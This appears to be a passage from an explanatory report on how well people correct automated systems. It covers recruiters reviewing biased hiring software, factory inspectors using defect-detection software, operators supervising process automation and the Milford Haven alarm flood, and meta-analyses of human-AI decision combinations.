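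The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, announced that bias fell by 13% among participants who took the test first, but the evidence for this is weak. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs rose by about 13%, and preference for Asian candidates for low-paid jobs fell by about as much. The timing of the test had a statistically significant effect on how participants' choices varied between well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

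The researchers also found no significant evidence that taking the test first changed how people responded to different recommendations. It may have made their choices less stereotypical in general without making them more resistant to the software. People's test scores did not predict their decisions either. An employer would need better evidence before relying on such a test to protect against biased software.

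### When recruiters can look for candidates themselves

Participants in the experiments chose from the applicants they were shown. Recruiters at Jobindex can search the database for others, either after going through the software's list of 100 recommended candidates or without using the list. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025.

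For each month, they divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted. The four-fifths rule uses the same kind of ratio. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower one means that recruiters contacted a smaller share of the women than of the men. For the software's own choices, they took as many names from the top of each list as the recruiter had contacted for that job.

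| Candidates | Number of jobs | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from later searches | 37,070 | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the software's list contacted the most balanced groups of candidates, even though the list was the least balanced. Most of the improvement came from the searches they ran afterwards. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiters and software is "more than the sum of its parts", and suggest that looking through the recommendations somehow improved the later searches.

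That conclusion is uncertain because recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, often based on a job's industry and how difficult it seemed. Gender balance varies a lot between kinds of work. For example, the ratio for contacted candidates was 0.59 for electricians and 1.01 for secretaries and receptionists. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs like electrician, the skipped jobs would look less balanced even if the list had no effect.

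The published figures suggest that most of the apparent benefit of using the list came from differences between the jobs or the candidates available for them. In the jobs where recruiters used the list, the software's 100 recommendations had an average ratio of 0.659, compared with 0.642 for all jobs, so the average where recruiters skipped it must have been roughly 0.61. The software made its lists before recruiters decided whether to use them, so their decisions can't have caused this gap of about 0.05. The gap is at least as large as the 0.04 gap between the recruiters who used the list and those who skipped it. For the software's top recommendations alone, the gap between the two kinds of job is about 0.03, which would still explain most of the apparent benefit.

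Comparing recruiters with the software on the same jobs is more reliable, because the mix of jobs can't explain any difference. In the jobs where recruiters used the list, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. These recruiters corrected part of the software's tilt towards men while choosing from its recommendations.

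Recruiters may not have been trying to correct the software. Jobindex removes names, photos and gender from its search results so that recruiters won't take them into account. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for a diverse shortlist, perhaps unconsciously. Or recruiters may use different criteria from the software, which may have learned older habits from when the results still showed names and photos.

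The ratio also improved as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. Among the software's recommendations, it was 0.650 for candidates whose summaries recruiters saw, 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think the extra attention made the choices fairer. They also suspect that workload explains some of the monthly variation, because Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods.

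A balanced list doesn't necessarily contain the best candidates. Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired, so the study can't show whether recruiters chose better candidates than the software did. Candidates were about equally likely to respond positively whether or not a list was balanced, which suggests that balance didn't make the lists less relevant. The main comparison covers everyone in the database, whatever their occupation, so a ratio below 1 can partly reflect which jobs employers were advertising.

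### Why the results differ

People can improve on software if they have information it lacks. The researchers in the European experiment gave the professionals only the facts about each applicant that the AI had. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to guess a maths score from a short application, which a statistical model can probably do better. In the American experiment the four candidates were equally good, so no extra knowledge could have led to a better choice. Recruiters at Jobindex analyse the job advert, read full CVs and have the results of their own searches, so they have more information on which to base their judgement.

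The laboratory results may therefore underestimate how well a good recruiter can correct hiring software when given a full application and enough time. They are a better guide to how recruiters perform when their employer shows them a score, a short summary and a button to confirm the rejection.

The need to break ties may also explain why participants followed the software so much more closely in the American experiment than in the European one. The American participants had four minutes to choose among four equally suitable candidates, and a recommendation was a convenient way to decide. The European professionals had to state what kind of applicant they preferred before they saw any pairs, which may have made them more likely to stick to their own criteria. They were also choosing in their own field, although Dell'Acqua's experiment suggests that professional experience doesn't make people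 good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

How visible the bias is also matters, though the evidence conflicts. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports an experiment in which 260 people received recommendations that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. According to Wilson and colleagues, participants relied on the recommendations less when they noticed the bias. Yet the European professionals followed the biased tool as much as the fair one, despite an explicit warning. Perhaps people respond more to a bias they notice in a case they are deciding than to one they read about in the instructions. Sceptical people may also be more likely to notice a bias and less likely to follow the software whether or not they notice one.

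None of the experiments let participants search for other candidates. Someone choosing three people out of five can at best replace a poor recommendation with another candidate on the screen, while a recruiter with access to the database can find suitable people whom the software ranked too low to show. Searching is the only way to correct a wrong rejection, the most common hidden mistake in hiring. At Jobindex, the recruiters' own searches produced the most balanced results.

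Recruiters may also get better or worse at correcting software over time, which experiments lasting an hour or less can't detect. The Jobindex figures give some evidence of improvement. Among recruiters who used the list, the gender ratio of the people they contacted rose significantly over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the software's strengths and weaknesses, but the software's own lists for those jobs also became more balanced, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to recruiters.

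Surati and colleagues' interviews with American recruiters raise the concern that recruiters lose skill as they hand more of their work to AI. A recruiter who no longer defines job requirements or summarises candidates gets less practice at recognising a good applicant without help, and needs that skill to notice when the software is wrong. Interviews can show that recruiters have this concern, but measuring any loss of skill would require testing the same recruiters without AI before they start using it and again a year or two later.

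## How well do operators and inspectors correct production automation?

Researchers can measure how well people correct automation more easily in a factory than in recruitment, because they can establish which products are defective. Inspectors working without software typically miss about a fifth of defects. In an experiment at Siemens, workers who saw only the software's score for each product missed more defects than the software did. Workers who also saw where the software suspected a defect caught as many defects as it did and rejected fewer good products. Operators who supervise a running process have a harder job, because they may have to take over suddenly from a system that normally does the work.

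### How many defects inspectors find on their own

Judi See, a human factors specialist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has reviewed decades of research on inspectors and run a large experiment of her own. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, which she wrote with Drury and colleagues, gives typical error rates of 20% to 30%. Error rates can be as low as one in a thousand for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. In penetrant testing, where inspectors look for dye that has seeped into surface cracks, they find only about half the flaws.

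*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, by See, reports an experiment in which 82 inspectors from American nuclear weapons sites checked parts for eight kinds of defect. They correctly rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. The parts were small foil tabs that affect both the detonation and the safety of a weapon (See, 2014, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*). People who inspect such parts have good reason to reject anything doubtful.

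Signal detection theory separates an inspector's ability to tell good parts from bad ones from a general readiness to reject. Its measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of defective parts rejected) − z(share of good parts rejected),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For these inspectors, d′ is 1.04 + 0.39, or about 1.4. If they had kept the same ability but become lenient enough to reject only 3% of the good parts, they would have caught about a third of the defective ones. So a detection rate means little without the rate of false rejections.

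A second inspection helps less than one might expect because some defects are hard for everyone to see. If two inspectors each catch 80% of defects and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. But if each catches 95% of the four-fifths of defects that are easy to see and 20% of the rest, which also averages 80%, together they catch only 87%. In See's early results, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. She also had inspectors recheck tabs that an earlier inspector had been unsure about. The final results showed that this was neither effective nor efficient, though partway through she had thought it might improve accuracy.

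Employers can't easily solve the problem by choosing better inspectors either. Airport baggage screeners differ greatly in how many threats they find, but See and colleagues report that no test or group of tests had explained more than 4% of the variation in any reasonably large sample.

People and machines may do better together. The same paper describes a 1983 study by Colin Drury and a colleague in which neither unaided inspectors nor a fully automatic system was effective at finding visual defects. A decade later, Drury and two other colleagues found that combinations of people, sensors and computers usually did better than any of them alone. When there is only one defect per million products, however, people can't usefully look for defects, so engineers watch instead for shifts in the process that would cause them.

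### The work at a re-check station

In many factories, a machine inspects every product and a human inspector checks the ones it flags. Suppose 50 of 10,000 circuit boards are defective, and the machine flags 98% of these and 3% of the good boards. The inspector then receives 49 defective boards and about 298 good ones, so about 86% of the flagged boards are good. The machine also passes one defective board.

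If the inspector performs as well as those in See's experiment, the boards end up as follows.

| | Defective boards | Good boards |
|---|---|---|
| Boards made | 50 | 9,950 |
| Boards the machine flags | 49 | about 298 |
| Boards the inspector then rejects | about 42 | about 104 |
| Boards the inspector returns to the line | about 7 | about 194 |

Without the inspector, the factory would scrap all 347 flagged boards, and one defective board would escape. The inspector saves 194 good boards but raises the number of defective boards that escape to about eight. An inspector who sees only flagged products can't reduce escapes and will probably increase them. Leaving aside the inspector's wages, the re-check saves money only if an escape costs less than about 26 times as much as scrapping a good board. That may be true of a board for a toy, but probably not of one for a car's brakes.

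The percentage of correct decisions is a poor way to judge this inspector. Someone who returned every flagged board to the line without looking would be right 86% of the time, but would let all 49 defective boards through. Defects should be easier to find among the flagged boards than in the whole output, because people find targets more readily when they are more common, and about one flagged board in seven is defective, compared with one in 200 overall. At half a minute each, checking the flagged boards also takes just under three hours, while checking all 10,000 would take more than 83.

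### When the software shows where to look

What inspectors see on the screen can make a large difference to their performance. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. The 48 workers in the final sample had an average of 13.8 years of experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, from photographs shown next to a picture of a faultless board.

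Software gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could make mistakes, but not how often it was right. A randomly chosen group saw only the score. The others also saw a heat map, a copy of the photograph with colours marking where the software had detected possible defects.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | Software alone |
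|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Correct verdicts that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong verdicts that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds | – |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective boards a worker rejects and the share of good boards they approve. Senoner and colleagues estimate that the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The heat map didn't slow the workers down.

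The percentages imply that the software missed two of the 28 defective boards and wrongly rejected three of the 172 good ones. Workers who saw only a score missed five defective boards on average. Since they corrected most of the software's few errors, the software must have correctly flagged at least four of those five. These workers overruled the software too readily, approving boards with low scores when they found nothing wrong with them.

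Workers with a heat map missed about two defective boards on average, as many as the software. They found nearly all the defects that the software missed, but approved about two boards that it had rightly flagged. They did better than the software on good boards, wrongly rejecting less than one each, compared with its three. If the main concern is defective boards getting through, a factory could therefore scrap every board that either the software or the worker rejected. In this experiment, that would have caught almost all the defects but wasted three or four good boards.

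Heat maps probably work largely by helping people search. Inspectors have to find a suspicious spot and then decide whether it is a defect, and See and colleagues consider the search the step most likely to fail. If the map points to an empty place on a circuit board, a worker only has to compare it with the reference picture. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with inexperienced people recruited online, the heat map raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as it had for the factory workers. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on knowing the product.

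In their second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the help of less accurate software. With a heat map, they followed more of the software's correct verdicts (82.1%, up from 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8%, down from 57.7%). They found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had the map. Heat maps seem to make people more willing to agree with software. This helps only if people can recognise a mistake when they look at the highlighted spot, which is easier with a missing component than with a faint shadow on a lung.

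The factory result also rests on only five software errors. Every worker saw the same five, so different errors might have produced another result. The published percentages are consistent with 22 workers who had only a score together leaving 15 of 110 wrong verdicts in place, and 26 workers who had a heat map leaving 4 of 130. In both experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, which is more than workers normally see on a production line but about the same as at the re-check station described above. Senoner now works at EthonAI, which sells quality-control software to manufacturers, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. However, the team registered its hypotheses in advance.

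### Why automation leaves people with the harder work

Operators of a continuous process watch an automatic control system and step in when it can't control the process, rather than reviewing a tray of rejected products. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement can make the operator's job harder.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with the results. She added that designers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, so operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, including handling unusual cases that nobody foresaw.

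Lack of practice makes it harder for operators to take over from automation. An operator who controls an oven by hand every day knows how long it takes to respond to the valve and adjusts the valve gently. One who has only watched for a year may open the valve, see no change and open it further, making the temperature swing above and below its target. Operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

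Practical knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argued that people remember best what they use often, and learn what works by trying it and seeing the result. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand and brought that knowledge to their new job, but their successors never had the chance to learn it.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process. An operator who responds to an alarm has to gain the same understanding quickly, while the situation is changing.

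Operators can't avoid this by paying attention all the time. Research on vigilance has shown that even motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Asking them to do so is also contradictory, because the plant bought the controller to make better or faster decisions than a person. The operator therefore can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

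Even the results may look normal long after a fault begins. Suppose the oven's door seal begins to leak. The controller adds more heat, and the temperature stays at 180 degrees. The temperature starts to fall only when the valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large. Someone controlling the oven by hand would have noticed much earlier that it needed more and more heat.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators have the fewest chances to learn on the job. She argued from earlier research and didn't measure how often these problems outweigh the benefits of automation. Later experiments tested parts of her argument.

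### What happens when operators have to take over

People who have left a task to a machine are worse at resuming it when the machine fails. The usual name for this problem comes from *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), in which Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris linked it to a loss of skill and situation awareness. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

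In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, participants chose routes with help from a computer whose role ranged from offering advice to making the whole decision. The computer then failed, and participants had to choose for themselves. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well, although they had noticed the basic facts about as often. Endsley and Kiris concluded that these participants had taken in the information passively, without having to use it. An operator may similarly know every reading on the screen without realising what the readings mean together.

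Researchers in Berlin studied a task closer to process control using AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Participants had to keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When something broke, a computer diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, and the researchers measured complacency by counting how many of those readings each participant skipped.

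Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested 24 participants using AutoCAMS. All of them knew that the computer could be wrong, but only half saw it give a wrong diagnosis during training. That half later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. When the computer gave a wrong diagnosis in the main test, some participants accepted it, and these tended to be the ones who had checked least. Seeing the computer fail during training improved checking but didn't reliably prevent people from following wrong advice (commission errors).

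Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch compared three versions of the aid in 2012. One only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended a repair, and the most automated also carried out the repair. All three improved performance and reduced workload compared with having no aid. People accepted wrong diagnoses with every version, but those who had used the most automated one had more trouble managing faults when they worked without it.

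In a second experiment, the same researchers found three ways people ended up following wrong advice from the computer. Some didn't open all the readings they needed. Others saw a reading that contradicted the computer but dismissed it. The rest opened the right reading but didn't take in what it showed. Someone who knows only which screens an operator opened can detect the first problem but not the other two.

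In 2014, Onnasch, Manzey and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more to gather and analyse information, choose an action and carry it out.

| As the degree of automation rises | Effect |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | Clearly improves |
| Workload while the automation works | Falls, but less consistently |
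| Performance when the automation fails | Gets worse |
| Situation awareness | Gets worse |

The harm was most likely when the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. This is a reason to expect less trouble from a heat map than from an ejector that removes products by itself. But the combined analysis compared patterns of statistical significance across quite different tasks, so a factory can't use it to estimate how much worse its operators would become.

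The pattern may also depend on who takes part. Many of these experiments used students who had learned the task that week. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power station and reported in 2020 that they did not find the expected trade-off. Professionals may know a plant well enough to keep track of it without controlling it by hand. Experiments with novices are therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it goes wrong in a well-run control room. The design of the automation matters too. Vu and colleagues describe a nuclear power study in which operators supervised automation better when they could see which parts of it were running, how they worked and how they affected one another.

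### Whether people lose their skills

Direct evidence of skill loss is scarce in industry too. Vu and colleagues' review of the human factors literature lists loss of process knowledge as a long-term effect of inactivity, but much of that literature is based on research in cockpits, vehicles and laboratories.

Ford came to value old skills again after using AI in quality control, but its experience doesn't show that operators had forgotten them. *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz, July 2026), published on the car website Motor1, reported that Ford had deployed 900 AI-powered cameras to find defects. Charles Poon, a vice president of engineering, admitted that the company had mistakenly thought giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce good products. It had also paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Ford has since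 added more than 350 experienced specialists, who work with newer employees and help improve the software.

IBTimes UK's *AI Backfires at Ford* reports that the company had sacked hundreds of engineers in favour of AI, and that many knowledgeable engineers left before Ford could build their expertise into its systems. But in its statement to Motor1, Ford said it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", and didn't mention any dismissals.

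Ford then came top among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power Initial Quality Study, a survey of problems with new cars, after reducing its problems by 41 per 100 vehicles. The specialists may have helped, but Ford also improved its software and reorganised its engineering and manufacturing teams, so the ranking doesn't show how much the specialists contributed. The case is evidence that a company can lose expertise when people leave, but it doesn't show whether people who stay lose their own skills.

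Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied an analogous task, colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Four medical centres in Poland had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, much as a heat map does on a picture of a circuit board. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a common kind of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

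Chance would not easily explain a fall this large, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who used the software or when. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. Doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise a growth within three months. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark one and searched less actively. If inspectors do the same, a heat map could improve their work while it is on the screen but make it worse when the software fails.

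### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

Control rooms use alarms so that operators don't have to watch every reading. But during a serious fault, alarms can arrive too fast for anyone to make sense of them, which engineers call an alarm flood. The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated it.

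A thunderstorm that Sunday morning upset several parts of the refinery. As operators tried to restore normal running, liquid kept flowing into a debutaniser, a tower that separates butane from heavier products. The valve that should have let liquid out was shut, but the control system showed it as open. The tower filled and overflowed into the flare system, which is meant to burn off excess gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1:23 p.m., about five hours after the trouble started. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and the damage cost about £48 million.

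The two operators at the Milford Haven refinery had to handle 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, later published guidance for alarm rates in the ten minutes after a major upset. It treats fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive, compared with a rate of 250 every ten minutes at Milford Haven.

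In an alarm flood, one fault can push dozens of readings out of range, and each reading can have its own alarm, so operators may see many symptoms before they see the cause. Each of the 275 alarms may have been correct, unlike the false alarms that lead people to ignore warnings. Greater vigilance wouldn't have given the operators time to work through the list.

The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also reports that the company had maintained its equipment and instruments poorly and had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and that people tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

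The operators' screens had no overview of the process either. Comparing the flows into and out of the tower could have exposed the false reading, as it could have at Texas City eleven years later. The operators had hours to do this, but they would have had to piece the figures together from separate screens while alarms kept interrupting them.

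## When does a human check make decisions worse?

A human check makes decisions worse when the reviewer overturns more right decisions than wrong ones. This can happen even if the reviewer is skilled and careful, because most of a good system's decisions are already right, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals can outnumber the errors the reviewer corrects.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the software's right decisions. Accuracy then changes by

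e·d − (1 − e)·f.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions when the reviewer corrects 30% of errors and overturns 5% of right decisions.

| | Software wrong 15% of the time | Software wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors | 150 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 45 | 6 |
| Right decisions the reviewer overturns | 42.5 | 49 |
| Accuracy of software alone | 85% | 98% |
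| Accuracy with the reviewer | 85.25% | 93.7% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 51% | 11% |

With the same skill in both cases, the reviewer adds a quarter of a percentage point to the weaker system's accuracy and takes 4.3 points off the better one's. The check breaks even when the system's error rate, *e*, equals f / (d + f), where *d* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns. For this reviewer, that is about 14%. If software is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 30% of its errors improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than 0.6% of its right decisions.

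In the experiment at Siemens's circuit board factory, the software was wrong on about 2.5% of the boards. By the formula, workers who saw only its score lowered accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, while those who also saw a heat map raised it by about 1.1 points. The difference came mostly from how often workers overturned a correct verdict, which was 6.5% of the time without the heat map and 1.4% with it.

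Reviewers tend to check software less as it becomes more accurate, which lowers both *d* and *f*. In the extreme case, the reviewer confirms everything, and the employer pays for a check that changes nothing. Telling reviewers to override more often raises both rates again, and this does the most harm when the software is accurate.

### When one error costs more than another

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but employers and the people affected don't. Let *L* be the cost of leaving one of the software's errors in place, *K* the cost of overturning a right decision, and *c* the cost of a review. The average gain from reviewing a case is

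e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·K − c.

Suppose an inspector rechecks brake parts that a camera has passed, and one in 10,000 of them is defective. With the same rates as before, the inspector scraps 5% of the good parts, so accuracy falls by five points. If a part costs €10 and the inspector's time 25 cents, the check costs about 75 cents per part. It also stops three defective parts in every 100,000 from getting through. If each of those would have led to a crash and a recall costing €1 million, the check saves €30 per part on average. It pays for itself if a missed defect costs more than about €25,000.

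An inspector would probably find fewer than 30% of defects this rare, because people miss more targets when targets are scarce. But even an inspector who found only 1% would save €1 per part. A check that makes the average decision worse can therefore be justified if a missed defect would be catastrophic. The same reasoning supports letting any worker stop a production line, even if most stops are unnecessary.

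This argument holds only if the inspector can see some of the defects that the camera misses. If both overlook the same hairline cracks, *d* is zero and the check is a waste however high the stakes. The check also has to beat the alternatives, since a second camera of a different type or a strength test might prevent more escapes for the same money.

In hiring, wrongly rejecting an applicant usually does more harm than wrongly advancing one, because an employer can still turn down an unsuitable applicant at the interview but usually loses a rejected one permanently. In the earlier example, software rejected 360 applicants, 30 of them suitable. A reviewer with the rates above would recover nine of the suitable applicants and wrongly advance about 16 or 17 others. Accuracy would fall by two percentage points. If an interview costs €100, the employer would spend about €280 on interviews for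 each suitable person recovered, plus the time spent reading the files. That would be worth paying if the employer is short of candidates, but not if it already has more good applicants than jobs.

### What the experiments show on average

A large review of experiments supports the view that a human check can make decisions worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, as in most human review.

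People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, includes an example of each.

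| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* similarly argues that to override only the wrong recommendations, a reviewer would need a "God's eye view" of when the AI is mistaken. Someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones can't reliably tell when the AI has misjudged one.

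Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

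These averages don't mean every employer should remove its reviewers. An employer can choose the better of person and software only if it knows which is better, and in hiring it rarely does. The experiments also mostly measured speed, quality or accuracy. In their 2024 paper, Vaccaro and her colleagues say it may still be worth keeping people who can prevent rare but very damaging errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

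Some combinations of people and AI do better than either alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on ordering stock in which both people and a language model received recommendations from a standard ordering formula. People who also saw the language model's advice scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better alternative without that collaboration, which scored 0.484. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

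Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that the 2024 average is too low because most participants had no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind that average described experiments in which people were told whether their answers had been right. With such feedback, human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the evidence is tentative.

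If feedback does matter, inspectors have an advantage over recruiters. Recruiters seldom get feedback, so they work under the conditions in which combinations of human and machine did worst.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

One study, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017), did have data on how hires turned out at 15 companies that had introduced an online test for jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The test covered skills, personality and job scenarios, and rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they preferred.

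Staff turnover was a serious problem because the median employee left after 99 days, the first weeks of which were paid training. Employees hired after a workplace introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, cases in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. This rate averaged 22% and varied widely among the 445 managers.

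A manager who overrules the test may know something useful from the interview, or may be biased or mistaken. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If useful knowledge were the main reason for exceptions, those hires should have stayed longer. Workplaces with many exceptions also gained less from the test. An exception rate one standard deviation above average cut the gain from about 25% to about 9%.

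Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, which they could measure for about a quarter of the employees. Managers therefore do not appear to have been giving up long service to get faster workers. Some green and yellow applicants were passed over for a red applicant from the same pool, then hired in a later month. They stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant.

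The study has no record of job offers, so if every green applicant turns down the job, a manager who hires a yellow one wrongly appears to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers used only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely. Also, no one randomly chose which managers could overrule the test, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways.

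The finding is stronger evidence against frequent overrides than against all overrides. A manager who makes three well-founded exceptions a year could be making better decisions than the test alone, and the comparison between managers wouldn't show it. The jobs were also simple, with little teamwork, and Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's own information to be more valuable for complex jobs.

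The test was also an unusually good one to follow, because its developer had chosen the questions by comparing earlier applicants' answers with their later job performance. Many CV screens are instead trained on past recruiters' choices. A manager who overrules such a screen is departing from those recruiters' habits, so the study is weak evidence that the manager would be wrong.

### When software conducts the interview

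Two large field experiments seem to show that AI recruits better than people, but people kept an important role in both.

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned the interviews for about 70,000 applications to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The voice agent used the same interview guide as the recruiters.

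| Share of all applicants | Effect of the AI interviewer compared with a human one |
|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 12% higher (9.73%, compared with 8.70%) |
| Started the job | 18% higher |
| Still employed after a month | 17% higher |

Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test, so the experiment shows what happened when a machine collected the information and a person judged it. The AI covered more of the required topics, which probably helped. The recruiters also gave more weight to the language test when the AI had done the interview.

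Some of the benefit could instead come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a company could do with two people. Recruiters who interviewed an applicant also assessed that interview, while those who assessed an AI interview hadn't conducted it. In the AI interviews, 5% of applicants quit because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical difficulties. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

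The second experiment used more software in both conditions. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 36,862 applicants for a junior programming job into two groups. In one, recruiters chose 35 finalists using application materials and an algorithm's CV scores. In the other, applicants had an AI video interview, and recruiters chose 35 finalists from those who passed. Human interviewers who didn't know which group a finalist came from made the final decision.

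People chose the finalists and decided on the offers in both groups, but the software made most of the rejections in the AI interview group. Of the 5,560 people who completed the interview, only 286 met the pass mark, and nobody tested whether a recruiter would have advanced any of the others.

The final interviewers passed 54% of the AI interview group's finalists and 34% of the CV group's. Although the study had almost 37,000 applicants, these rates come from 70 finalists, with 19 passes in the AI interview group and 12 in the CV group. The 20-point difference has a standard error of 12 points, so the true difference could easily be close to zero or twice as large. A later check of LinkedIn profiles gives some support for a difference, since finalists from the AI interview group were 17 points more likely to have found a new job within five months. Two of the researchers work for micro1,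 the company that sells the interview software.

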